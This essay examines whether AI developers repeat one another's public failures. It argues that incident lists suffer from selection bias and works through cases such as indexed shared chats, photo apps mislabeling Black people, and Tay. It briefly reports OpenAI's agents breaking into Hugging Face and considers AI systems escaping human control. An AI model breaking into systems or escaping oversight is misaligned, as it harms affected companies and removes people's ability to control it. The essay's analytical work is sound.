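# Public AI failures that rival developers avoided, and how selection bias distorts the record of repeats

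## The claim that AI developers repeat each other's public failures

Companies that build AI systems sometimes fail publicly, as when a driverless car kills a pedestrian or a facial recognition system leads police to arrest an innocent person. Competitors learn of these failures from the news, but people disagree about whether they change anything in response. One common view is that they mostly do not, so companies tend to repeat each other's failures.

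A well-known source of this claim is Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher who in late 2018 began the work that became the AI Incident Database. A paper introducing the database, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), came out in November 2020. In it, McGregor wrote that AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings" and that, as a result, "companies repeatedly make the same mistakes". McGregor repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), adding that without a shared record of what has gone wrong "every product team starts from zero".

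The claim is that the same mistakes keep happening, and that they do so because developers have no shared record to consult. It doesn't specify whether companies repeat their own mistakes or each other's. A public catalogue would do little for a company that forgets its own mistakes. It helps when one company's failure could have warned another, so the claim worth testing is that companies repeat each other's mistakes.

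### What incident databases are for

An incident database is a public catalogue of AI failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists McGregor's AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor among the best known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that both take their incidents from news articles. The AI Incident Database accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. By March 2026 it held 1,366 distinct incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

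The AI Incident Database is intended for prevention, and its *About* page states the hope that later researchers and developers "may mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". McGregor's paper gives examples of how this could work. In one, a product manager planning a video recommender for children looks up the time YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos and writes product requirements accordingly. In another, a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation finds the case in which software mistranslated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and the user was arrested.

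*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor. In 92 of them, something went wrong with no attacker involved, for example when an agent ran a destructive command. The paper compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and finds that every test case depends on an instruction planted by an attacker. A developer whose agent passed every case would still not know whether it could do damage without an attacker.

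Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. They also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, which makes repeats harder to count.

### The evidence behind the claim

The 2020 paper offers thin support for such a sweeping claim, and most of it comes from outside AI. McGregor's leading example is commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes this partly to investigators' long practice of archiving accidents and near-accidents. The other example is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a numbered public list of disclosed software security flaws that had 141,076 entries at the time. Both examples are good reasons to build a catalogue of AI failures,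 but they don't show whether AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes in 2020.

The paper presents each AI case as a single event, with no later repeat at a second company. The cases include the children's videos, the mistranslated greeting, and a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. McGregor acknowledges that the data could not show whether companies repeat each other's failures, since researchers still lacked the means to track AI incidents "at the population level". For instance, a search of the database for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents, but it was difficult to tell from them how the rate of such incidents was changing.

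The paper therefore assumes that mistakes are repeated and does not try to prove it. McGregor and the database's other editors have probably read more accounts of AI going wrong than anyone else, so their sense that they have seen a story before deserves some weight. But they read almost entirely about failures, so they would not have come across a company that read about a competitor's accident and quietly fixed its own product.

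The 2026 restatement mainly adds an explanation for companies' silence about their failures. McGregor argues that they hesitate to document failures because a written record of harm can surface in a lawsuit. Many nonetheless collect user complaints and bug reports, and McGregor tells their lawyers that the technology is broadly getting safer through engineering effort. If that is right, companies do some of their learning where outsiders cannot see it, possibly including learning from rivals.

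The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose took a less gloomy view. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), he judged that after a Microsoft chatbot misbehaved in public, other companies "locked down their chatbots" and stripped out anything like a strong personality. Neither writer's judgment is based on a count of cases.

### Why the answer matters

AI companies build similar things, often by similar methods, so a fault in one company's system is a clue about the others. Some vocabulary makes this easier to state. The *original failure* is the first publicly disclosed failure of a given kind. A *rival* is another developer that offers a comparable AI product or trains comparable models. An *exposed rival* is a rival with a product or a training process in which the same failure could have happened. (A company with no voice product cannot repeat a failure of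 voice cloning, however careless it is.)

Suppose an original failure does little harm, four rivals are vulnerable to the same failure, and each repeat has a one in twenty chance of being serious. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the repeats as independent. If all four rivals ignore the warning and each has the failure once, the chance that at least one repeat is serious is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. If two of them heed the warning and avoid the failure, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. If all four do, it is zero.

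Much of the optimism about advanced AI depends on developers being able to learn from failures. Many researchers once feared that they would have to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, at the first attempt. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that the problem is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, fears that there is not enough time for this.

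Garriga-Alonso's argument depends heavily on what "we" means. If companies learn from each other's failures, the industry is a single learner with many attempts; otherwise, each company is a separate learner and has to make the mistake itself. This applies even to failures far worse than any so far. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* considers AI systems that escape human control one by one, in different countries and without coordinating. If two escapes are six months apart rather than days, people have more time to deal with the first before the second gets going, but that time is much less useful if the second system's developer has paid no attention to the first escape.

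A developer that studies every failure at every rival will still at some point run a system unlike any before it. Learning from rivals improves the odds at that point but doesn't make the situation familiar. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, draws a comparison with Mars Observer, a space probe that failed on its way to Mars. The builders had earlier probes to learn from, and without them Mars Observer might have failed sooner, but none of those probes was exactly like it.

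There is also no guarantee that the lessons of a failure reach rival developers. This year OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials placed the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends that policymakers close this gap. For now, rivals depend largely on the news and on whatever the failing company chooses to publish.

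### What a list of repeats leaves out

Selection bias is error that arises when the way cases enter a record depends on the outcome under study. If someone tried to find out how often an airline loses luggage by asking the people in line at its lost-luggage desk, nearly all of them would say the airline had lost their bag, because that is why they are in line. Asking five hundred people instead of five wouldn't improve the estimate, because the survey would still leave out passengers whose bags arrived.

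A list of repeated AI failures has the same defect, because it includes only the exposed rivals that repeated a failure and omits those that avoided it. Twelve repeats might come from 15 exposed rivals, in which case 80 percent failed the same way, or from 240, in which case 95 percent avoided the failure through learning or luck. The list would be identical in both cases, and adding more repeats would not show how many rivals avoided the failure.

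ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is a recent list of this sort. It covers a series of troubling disclosures, most of them about systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company whose agents stayed within bounds would have given the journalists nothing to include, so the timeline may well lead readers to think that the whole industry is failing in the same way, whether or not it is.

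The same selection bias could also support the opposite claim. An admirer of the industry could compile a long, accurate list of companies that learned from a competitor's failure and conclude that AI developers are very good at learning from each other.

People who keep incident records tend to warn against using them to measure how often failures happen. Kumar and colleagues include the aim of preventing repeated failures in their registry's full title, but they state that none of their counts estimates how common failures are, partly because "controls that hold are seldom reported". For 390 of their 487 records, the sources do not show how the safeguards performed. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives a similar warning about the confidential reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to file since 1976. It considers the reports potentially very effective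 for identifying hazards but generally advises against using them to work out distributions or trends.

McGregor cites a reliable measure of progress in aviation, deaths per passenger mile. Nearly all of those miles come from flights on which nothing went wrong, so even a complete archive of crashes could not have supplied the figure. Similarly, finding out how often AI developers repeat each other's failures would require knowing, for each original failure, how many rivals could have repeated it, including all those that did not.

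## How to decide whether a later failure is a repeat

Counting the rivals that repeated a failure requires a rule for what counts as a repeat, and news coverage does not supply one. In July 2026, conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude appeared in Google results. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* listed three companies with this problem, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) also listed three, but with Elon Musk's company xAI in place of Google. Neither list included Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although the same thing had happened to both.

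### The procedure

A reader can settle such disagreements by working through five steps in order.

1. Describe the original failure in words that someone could apply to a product they have not yet examined. "Google mishandled privacy" is too vague for this. "Chats that users shared by link turned up in search results" is specific enough.
2. Fix the date on which the failure became public. Rivals could not have learned from it earlier, however long it had been going on.
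3. List the exposed rivals, judging by what their products do. This has to come before any search for failures, because a list drawn from news reports will contain only companies that failed.
4. Find out when any similar failure at each exposed rival began. The date of the news report does not answer this. One company's disclosure often sends people looking for the same fault elsewhere, and what they find may be years old.
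5. Give each rival one of five outcomes.

The outcomes are as follows.

- A *repeat* is the same failure at an exposed rival, beginning after the original failure was public.
- An *already-present failure* is the same failure at a rival where it began before the original was public and came to light later.
- *Avoidance* means that someone checked an exposed rival over a stated period and did not find the failure, whatever the reason.
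- *Not exposed* means that the rival had no product or training process in which the failure could have happened.
- *Unknown* covers everything that the evidence cannot settle, usually because nobody checked or nobody can date the start.

A rival that nobody has checked may have the same failure, so a status of "unknown" is not evidence that the rival avoided it.

Exact start dates are rare, but a rough limit is often enough. A failure cannot be older than the product it occurs in, and a dated forum complaint shows it had begun by that date. Archived help pages are better, since companies tend to rewrite them when a feature changes.

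Calling a failure a repeat means that it began after the original became public, not that the company ignored the warning. The company may never have heard of it, or may have considered the risk and accepted it. A failure that began two days after the original became public is still a repeat, but it hardly reflects badly on the company, so it helps to record the gap between the two dates.

### How the level of description changes the answer

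Most disagreements come from the first step, because whether two events match depends on how someone describes them. A description can focus on what users or the public saw, on the cause, or on the safeguard that would have prevented the failure.

Strangers could find users' shared chats with a Google search in the cases of both Google's Bard in 2023 and OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025, but the causes and the missing safeguards were different. Google meant to keep shared Bard chats out of search results but got a setting wrong, so Bard lacked a working default that excluded them. ChatGPT had such a default, according to OpenAI, but lacked a clear way to opt out of it. It offered a checkbox that put a chat into search results, and many users ticked it by accident or without understanding it. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) treats the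 ChatGPT case as a lesson in designing privacy choices, which would not describe Bard's case well.

A broad description of a failure makes it easy to find repeats. OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the Claude case to "inadequate privacy safeguards". Nearly every leak of personal data could be described that way. If the description is very narrow, no failure will ever count as a repeat, because no two companies run the same code. The choice of description also matters outside privacy. Persona drift, a chatbot's gradual departure over a conversation from the character its developer trained it to have, may look solved if the failure is "the chatbot declared its love for a user" and common if it is "a long conversation pulled the chatbot out of character".

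Even a small change in how a failure is described can make more cases count as repeats. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes shared chats that anyone could read on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. They repeat Bard's failure if it is described as "strangers could read shared chats", but not if it is described as "shared chats appeared in search results". A company could fix its search settings and still have chats in the archive.

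The remedy is to choose the level and write it down before looking at any rival. Otherwise, someone can loosen the description until a repeat appears, or tighten it until none does, depending on what they expect to find. Reporting the result at more than one level also helps. When the question is whether developers learn from each other, the missing safeguard is usually the best level to put first, because a rival can read about it and add it to its own product, while causes often lie in internal decisions that outsiders never see.

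### Shared chats in search results

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page with its own address. Anyone who has the address can open the page. Search engines usually learn that a page exists from a list that the site's owner submits or from a link on a page they already know, as Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* explains.

Site owners have two common tools for restricting search engines, and people often confuse them. A noindex instruction asks a search engine not to list a page, but the search engine has to open the page to see the instruction. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs that read pages for search engines, should not open. According to Search Engine Journal, Google can still list the address of a blocked page if other pages link to it, and the block prevents Google from seeing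 any noindex instruction. Using both tools can therefore protect a page less well than using noindex alone.

The original failure was that shared Bard chats appeared in Google's search results. Gagan Ghotra posted a screenshot of them on X soon after Google introduced sharing, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to block Bard’s shared chats from showing in Google Search*. Willison (2023), a software developer, called it the previous day's bug on 27 September 2023, which dates the disclosure to 26 September. The share feature had not set the noindex instruction correctly. Google replied that it had never intended search engines to index the chats and was working on a block. Ghotra pointed out, in an exchange reproduced by VentureBeat, that most people thought only someone with the address could see a shared chat. Users of the other chatbots made the same assumption.

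Meta released its AI app in April 2025 with a public "Discover" feed of users' chats. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that by June people were posting conversations there, seemingly by accident. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that Google indexed chats from the feed and that Meta still allowed this in August.

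ChatGPT's failure has the easiest date to establish, because Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* compared archived help pages. On 26 April 2025 OpenAI's page stated that search engines did not index shared links, but by 28 April it stated that users could turn indexing on. OpenAI evidently added the checkbox at about that time, 19 months after Bard's failure became public. Fast Company later found almost 4,500 conversations in Google's results, some of them about users' mental health. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear". OpenAI removed the option on 31 July, and it is still unavailable according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*.

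Musk responded to OpenAI's retreat by posting "Grok FTW" ("for the win") in praise of xAI's chatbot. Three weeks later Nolan reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Grok's share button had published each one on a page open to search engines, without a warning. The exposure probably began in January 2025. SEO Sherpa's *When Grok Goes Public* dates the feature to that month, and Amnezia, a maker of privacy software, writes that researchers warned about the leak then, but both are company blogs with something to sell. xAI did not release Grok until November 2023, so the exposure must have begun after Bard's became public. The links later disappeared from search results, and xAI did not comment.

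In September 2025, Forbes found hundreds of Claude conversations in search results, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. Anthropic told Forbes that it blocked crawlers and that the chats were visible only because users had posted the links online. One user whom Forbes contacted denied posting a link. The chats then disappeared from the results.

Shared Claude chats were back in search results in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of them, some containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. WIRED found an archived copy of Anthropic's robots.txt file that had blocked crawlers from shared chats since at least September 2025, but the sample of chat pages it checked had no noindex tag. On 27 July Search Engine Journal did find a noindex instruction in the header that Anthropic's server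 sends with each page, but the crawler block prevented Google from reading it. It is unclear when Anthropic added the header. Anthropic's help page *Public links for shared chats* now states that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction, but it does not mention the crawler block, which Anthropic would have to lift for Google to read the instruction.

DeepSeek's case became news a few days before Claude's second one. *Google indexing DeepSeek chats* (Okunytė, 2026) reported that David Konitzny, a researcher at the search analytics company Peec AI, had found shared DeepSeek chats in Google with a simple search. DeepSeek's notice told users that "anyone with the link" could view a chat but did not mention search engines. Reddit users had discussed the problem in 2025, so it was at least several months old.

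The table sorts these cases with Bard as the original failure and describes the failure by its visible event: chats that users shared by link or feed appeared in search results.

| Product and date of report | When the exposure began | Protection against indexing | What changed afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, September 2023 | Soon after sharing launched | Noindex, wrongly set | Google blocked indexing | Original failure |
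| Meta AI, June 2025 | April 2025 or later | None; public feed | Indexing still allowed in August 2025 | Repeat |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | About 26–28 April 2025 | Off by default, with an opt-in checkbox | OpenAI removed the checkbox | Repeat |
| Grok, August 2025 | Probably by January 2025 | None, and no warning | Links left search results | Repeat |
| Claude, September 2025 | Undated | Crawler block | Chats left search results | Probable repeat |
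| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 2025 or earlier | No effective block | No reported change | Repeat |
| Claude, July 2026 | Second appearance | Crawler block; noindex unreadable to Google | Noindex on every shared chat, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's own failure again |

DeepSeek's exposure counts as a repeat even without a start date, because the company released its first models in November 2023, after Bard's failure was public. Claude's case is less certain. Anthropic opened Claude's website to the public in July 2023, so its exposure could predate Bard's only if it began in the site's first eleven weeks, which is possible but unlikely.

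### How the outcomes change

On this count, all five rivals repeated Google's failure. This is weaker evidence than it seems that companies do not learn from each other, partly because the table leaves out any chatbot that had a share button but kept its chats out of search.

The count of repeats also depends on whether a failure is described by its missing safeguard or by its cause. The missing safeguard might be described as "the company had no working default that kept shared chats out of search", and the cause as "the company meant to keep shared chats out of search, and its technical settings failed to do so".

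| Rival | Visible event | Missing safeguard | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Repeat | Repeat | Not exposed |
| OpenAI | Repeat | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Repeat | Repeat | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Probable repeat | Probable repeat | Probable repeat |
| DeepSeek | Repeat | Repeat | Unknown |

The number of repeats falls from five to four to one as the levels narrow. Meta was not exposed to Google's mistake because it deliberately put the chats on a public feed and had no block to get wrong. OpenAI's result is unknown at the two narrower levels because the evidence for its default is its own account. To record an avoidance, someone would have to create shared links without ticking the box and confirm that they stayed out of search results. xAI and DeepSeek have not said whether they meant to block search engines. Only Anthropic clearly attempted the same thing as Google and failed for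 a similar reason, although TechSpot reports that Anthropic blamed users' behavior and denied a system failure.

The choice of original failure matters as much. Many people first heard of the problem through ChatGPT, and Peec AI describes DeepSeek's case as a repeat of ChatGPT's, which it places in 2024, although OpenAI did not add the checkbox until 2025. Moving the starting date to 31 July 2025, when OpenAI removed the option, is alone enough to reduce the count from five repeats to none. Meta's case drops out because it was already public. Grok becomes an already-present failure, since its chats had probably been open to search engines for six months. Claude and DeepSeek become unknown, because no published evidence shows whether their exposures began before or after that date.

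A failure that was already present when the original became public can still show that a company did not learn. xAI could have checked its own share button on the day OpenAI removed the checkbox, yet Grok's chats were still in search results three weeks later, while Musk was using the episode as advertising. This makes it worth recording how long such failures lasted after the original became public. If DeepSeek's chats were already in Google in July 2025, they stayed there for about a year.

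### When a company repeats its own failure

Anthropic appears twice in the case but should count only once in a tally of rivals. Counting both events would raise the tally from five to six and make the industry look worse because one company failed twice. The second event belongs in a separate column for companies that repeat their own failures.

The number of failures again depends on whether we count visible events or missing safeguards. The visible event happened twice, since Claude's chats left the search results in 2025 and came back in 2026. The missing safeguard was probably one long failure that people noticed twice, because the crawler block that had proved inadequate in September 2025 was still in place in July 2026.

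Anthropic had already had this failure and answered press questions about it, so McGregor's explanation for repeated mistakes, that developers have no shared record to consult, does not fit this part of the case. According to WIRED, the September 2025 Forbes article pointed out that a robots.txt file could not guarantee that search engines would leave the chats out.

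## How to find failures that rivals avoided

News coverage of failures leaves out the companies that avoided them, so a reader has to look for evidence of avoidance in sources written about AI products for other reasons.

### Where avoidance leaves traces

Launch announcements are a good place to start. A company releasing a risky product often lists its precautions and occasionally mentions the accident that prompted them. System cards, which AI developers publish alongside a model to describe its risks and test results, are more detailed and sometimes give figures. But the company writes both, and a list of precautions shows what it intended, which may differ from what happened after launch.

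A removed feature is also a sign of an avoided failure, and outsiders can check for one by searching for a word and getting no results. Companies seldom announce removals, but customers complain about them in dated posts on support forums.

Journalists sometimes run the same test on several companies' products. These comparisons are unusually valuable because the journalist picks the companies before knowing the results, so the article also covers the ones that did well. But most of these comparisons cover a single day and a few examples.

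Former employees can describe precautions that never became public, including decisions not to release a product. But they know only what they saw while they were there, and some have a personal interest in how the events are described.

### Telling learning from luck

An avoidance, one of the five outcomes in the procedure for classifying rivals, can have several explanations. The rival may have learned from the original failure. It may instead have taken the precaution years earlier, and dates can often show whether it did. Or its product may differ in a way that makes the failure unlikely, as with a photo service that can apply only a few dozen labels to pictures.

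A rival system that passes a test may also have been lucky. Suppose a photo app labels one in every thousand pictures of Black people as apes. Someone who tries 44 such pictures has a 96 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.999⁴⁴). They would need to try about 3,000 pictures without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

Three grades describe how strongly the evidence points to learning.

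- *Stated learning*: the rival says that it acted because of the original failure.
- *Matching change*: nobody gives a reason, but the timing and form of a change at the rival fit the original failure.
- *Absence only*: someone checked and did not find the failure, and nothing else connects the rival's conduct to the original.

A former employee who took part in the decision can also supply evidence of stated learning, though one person's memory deserves less weight than a company's own account. Companies may falsely claim to have learned from a competitor's failure, either for good publicity or to disguise a decision they made to save money. But the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes discourages them from admitting that they knew about a danger, so stated learning is probably rarer than actual learning.

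The form of a rival's change is usually better evidence than its timing that the rival was responding to the failure. Companies change their products all the time, so some change will follow almost any failure. A change that shares an unusual feature with the original company's fix is less likely to be a coincidence.

The grade is separate from the outcome. A company can study a rival's failure closely, say so in print, and still repeat it.

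### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which sorted pictures by content so that users could search for "dog" or "beach". At the end of June Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labeled pictures of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Google apologized. According to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, promised longer-term work on which words to be careful about in photos of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

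Blocked words are the part of a fix that outsiders can see. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. The app could still find baboons and orangutans.

Five years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) also examined Google's competitors. The reporters collected 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them in four companies' apps. The table adds an outcome and a grade for each rival.

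| App | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals | Outcome | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys | Not a rival | Not applicable |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Accurate, except for most primates | Avoidance | Matching change |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Similarly loose results | Avoidance, on a thin check | Absence only |
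| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing for any animal | Not exposed | None |

Apple's app, like Google's, could find lemurs, which are primates but distant relatives of humans. An app that can identify a lemur should also be able to identify a gorilla, so technical weakness is a poor explanation for the gap. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher interviewed by the newspaper, speculated that both companies could now tell apes from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again.

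The timing also fits. Apple added object search to Photos only in 2016, after Google's failure, so the gap in Apple's search cannot predate that failure. By 2019, an iPhone user had complained on Apple's support forum that the software could not find monkeys.

Museum of Failure's online exhibit *Google PHOTOS* states that Apple "learned from Google's mistake and simply copied their fix". That is probably right, but Apple declined to comment to the Times and could have found the same fault in its own testing. Without an explanation from Apple, the case counts only as a matching change.

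Apple was exposed to this failure even though its app never applies the word "gorilla" and so cannot apply it to a person. Apple Photos labels other animals, and the missing words are the precaution. If removing a feature always counted as a lack of exposure, no company could avoid a failure by removing one. OneDrive is different because it found no animals of any kind, and there is no sign that Microsoft had switched off animal labels out of caution.

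The Times test is only limited evidence that Amazon avoided the error. Amazon had not disabled the word "gorilla", and the Times mentioned primates but no people when it described the results. However, only some of the 44 images showed people, so the test could easily have missed an error that happens once in a thousand pictures.

All these results describe the apps as they were in May 2023. Google has since added a search tool that runs on its Gemini models (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*), and we cannot tell from the older test how that tool behaves.

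### Flickr before Google, Facebook after

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, had this failure before Google did. It introduced automatic tags in early May 2015, and CNN (2015) reported on 21 May that the software had tagged a portrait of a Black man as "ape" and "animal". The software had given the same tags to a white woman wearing face paint, and it had tagged photos of concentration camps "jungle gym". Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that Flickr responded to complaints by removing some of the tags from the software's vocabulary, which is much the same remedy that Google later used.

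The British press had reported Flickr's failure by 20 May, and Google Photos launched on 28 May. If the failure is defined as "photo software tagged a Black person as an ape", Google's case is a repeat of Flickr's. But eight days is very little time to retrain or even recheck a product before release, so this repeat is weak evidence that Google ignored a warning.

The match between Google's and Flickr's failures is less clear if the description includes the cause. Two former Google employees told the Times that the company had trained its software on too few pictures of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before launch. CNN concluded from Flickr's mistake with the white woman that Flickr's software did not seem to take skin color into account. Apple avoided the failure under either description, because its object search came after both failures.

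Facebook repeated the failure in 2021, when its software asked viewers of a British tabloid's video featuring Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot. Facebook called the prompt an "unacceptable error" and disabled the topic recommendation feature, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

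The error is a repeat even though its start date is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 113* gives 27 June 2020, when the tabloid uploaded the video, in one field and an estimate of August 2021 in another. The error on the video cannot be older than the upload, and by then Google's failure had been public for five years.

The public learned of Facebook's failure because a viewer took a screenshot of something shocking, and learned that Apple had avoided one because reporters searched for gorillas on other companies' apps eight years after the fact.

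### The cost of removing a function

Removing a word from a search box is an easy way to prevent the failure, and there is a serious argument for doing it. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told the Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla, while a single mistake can do enormous social harm. With billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will reach someone. Google gave a similar reason for keeping the block.

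The block's obvious drawback is that people struggle to find their zoo pictures. When WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, some turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" and the rest were hard to find. The block also spread, since Google Photos searches found baboons and orangutans in the 2018 test but not in the 2023 test.

The block also hides the state of the underlying software. Google says it has improved its training images, but as long as Photos never uses the word, users cannot judge whether the app would still confuse a Black person with an ape. Apple avoided the visible failure, but users cannot tell whether its software would make the same mistake. The Times described an industry habit of restricting features that malfunction, and gave as another example the limits that Microsoft had just put on conversations with its Bing chatbot.

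A block also protects only the product that has it. Years after the Photos incident, a Nest home-security camera that Google was testing, which used AI to determine whether someone at the door was familiar, mistook some Black people for animals. Google rushed to fix the problem before any customer had the product. The Times learned of this from a person who worked at Google at the time.

Nest belongs to Google, so the episode doesn't count as a rival avoiding the failure. It still shows how an avoided failure can go unrecorded. Google caught the error in testing, the step its former employees considered too thin in 2015, and outsiders know about it only because one insider talked. If engineers at Apple or Amazon ever caught the same error before a launch, they probably left no public trace of it.

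The AI Incident Database records Apple's avoidance as a failure. Its *Incident 587* covers the Times test and lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as having allegedly harmed "Consumers relying on accurate image categorization and Minority groups". The OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023) also classes the story as an incident, with the AI-generated explanation that disabling the feature does not undo the original harm.

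The editors have a point, since losing a search function is itself a small harm. But the OECD entry describes harm caused by Google, and the Times article reports no case of Apple's photo app labeling a Black person as an ape. A reader who counted entries about gorillas and photo apps would count Apple as a second offender, when it is the strongest example of avoidance in the case.

### Other candidates

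In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Hostile users soon had it posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down and apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The design that rivals may have avoided is a public chatbot that learns directly from live users.

Meta was clearly exposed. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public web page where strangers could talk to it. Meta's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), sets out a cycle of collecting conversations and feedback, using them to improve the model and releasing it again. Meta used algorithms to filter out feedback that looked suspicious or give it less weight.

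Meta also tested that defense. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. The program was wrong 4 percent of the time when all the users were honest, and 31 percent of the time when half of them were trolls who usually gave the wrong label. The best defense discarded users whose labels looked wrong too often, then discarded suspicious messages from everyone else, which cut the error rate to 12 percent. But it raised the error rate from 21 to 28 percent when the trolls sent only toxic messages and marked them all as safe.

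The only evidence that Meta learned from Tay is that it built a defense against people who deliberately teach a chatbot bad behavior, which is how Tay went wrong. Meta did this six years later, and its launch post justified the filtering by the general problem of ill-intentioned users, without mentioning Tay. Whether Meta avoided the failure depends on how the failure is described. BlenderBot 3 was making antisemitic remarks within days of its launch, as Fortune (2022) reported, so the visible event happened again. However, users' feedback had probably not changed the model by then, because on 8 August Meta still described the conversations it had collected as material for future improvements. The remarks more likely came from the model's earlier training, its internet searches or the conversations themselves.

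Meta called the remarks painful and kept the demo running. Users had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages and flagged nearly 300 of them, or 0.11 percent, as inappropriate. Fortune remarked that attitudes had changed a lot since Microsoft quickly withdrew Tay, and that companies now treated such remarks as part of the training process.

Google kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public. Gaurav Nemade, a former employee who was LaMDA's first product manager, blames worries about public relations and the "dark cloud" that Tay had cast, according to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. His account is direct testimony that a rival's failure influenced Google. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* instead traces executives' caution to a series of episodes, including a staff member's claim that Google's AI was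 sentient, and to fears for the company's reputation and its search advertising business.

Both accounts could be true of different years. Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, and the claim of sentience became public in 2022, so that claim cannot explain anything Nemade saw. Google's case counts as "not exposed" because it had no public chatbot that could have failed in front of Twitter users. The reason belongs in a note beside the entry, since withholding a product may be the most cautious lesson a company can draw.

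xAI's case looks at first like a plain repeat. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, the former Twitter, and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. By that account Grok was echoing posts that it read, and had not absorbed them as training. It repeated Tay's failure if the failure is "hostile users' words shaped what the chatbot said in public", and did not if the failure is "the chatbot learned from live users".

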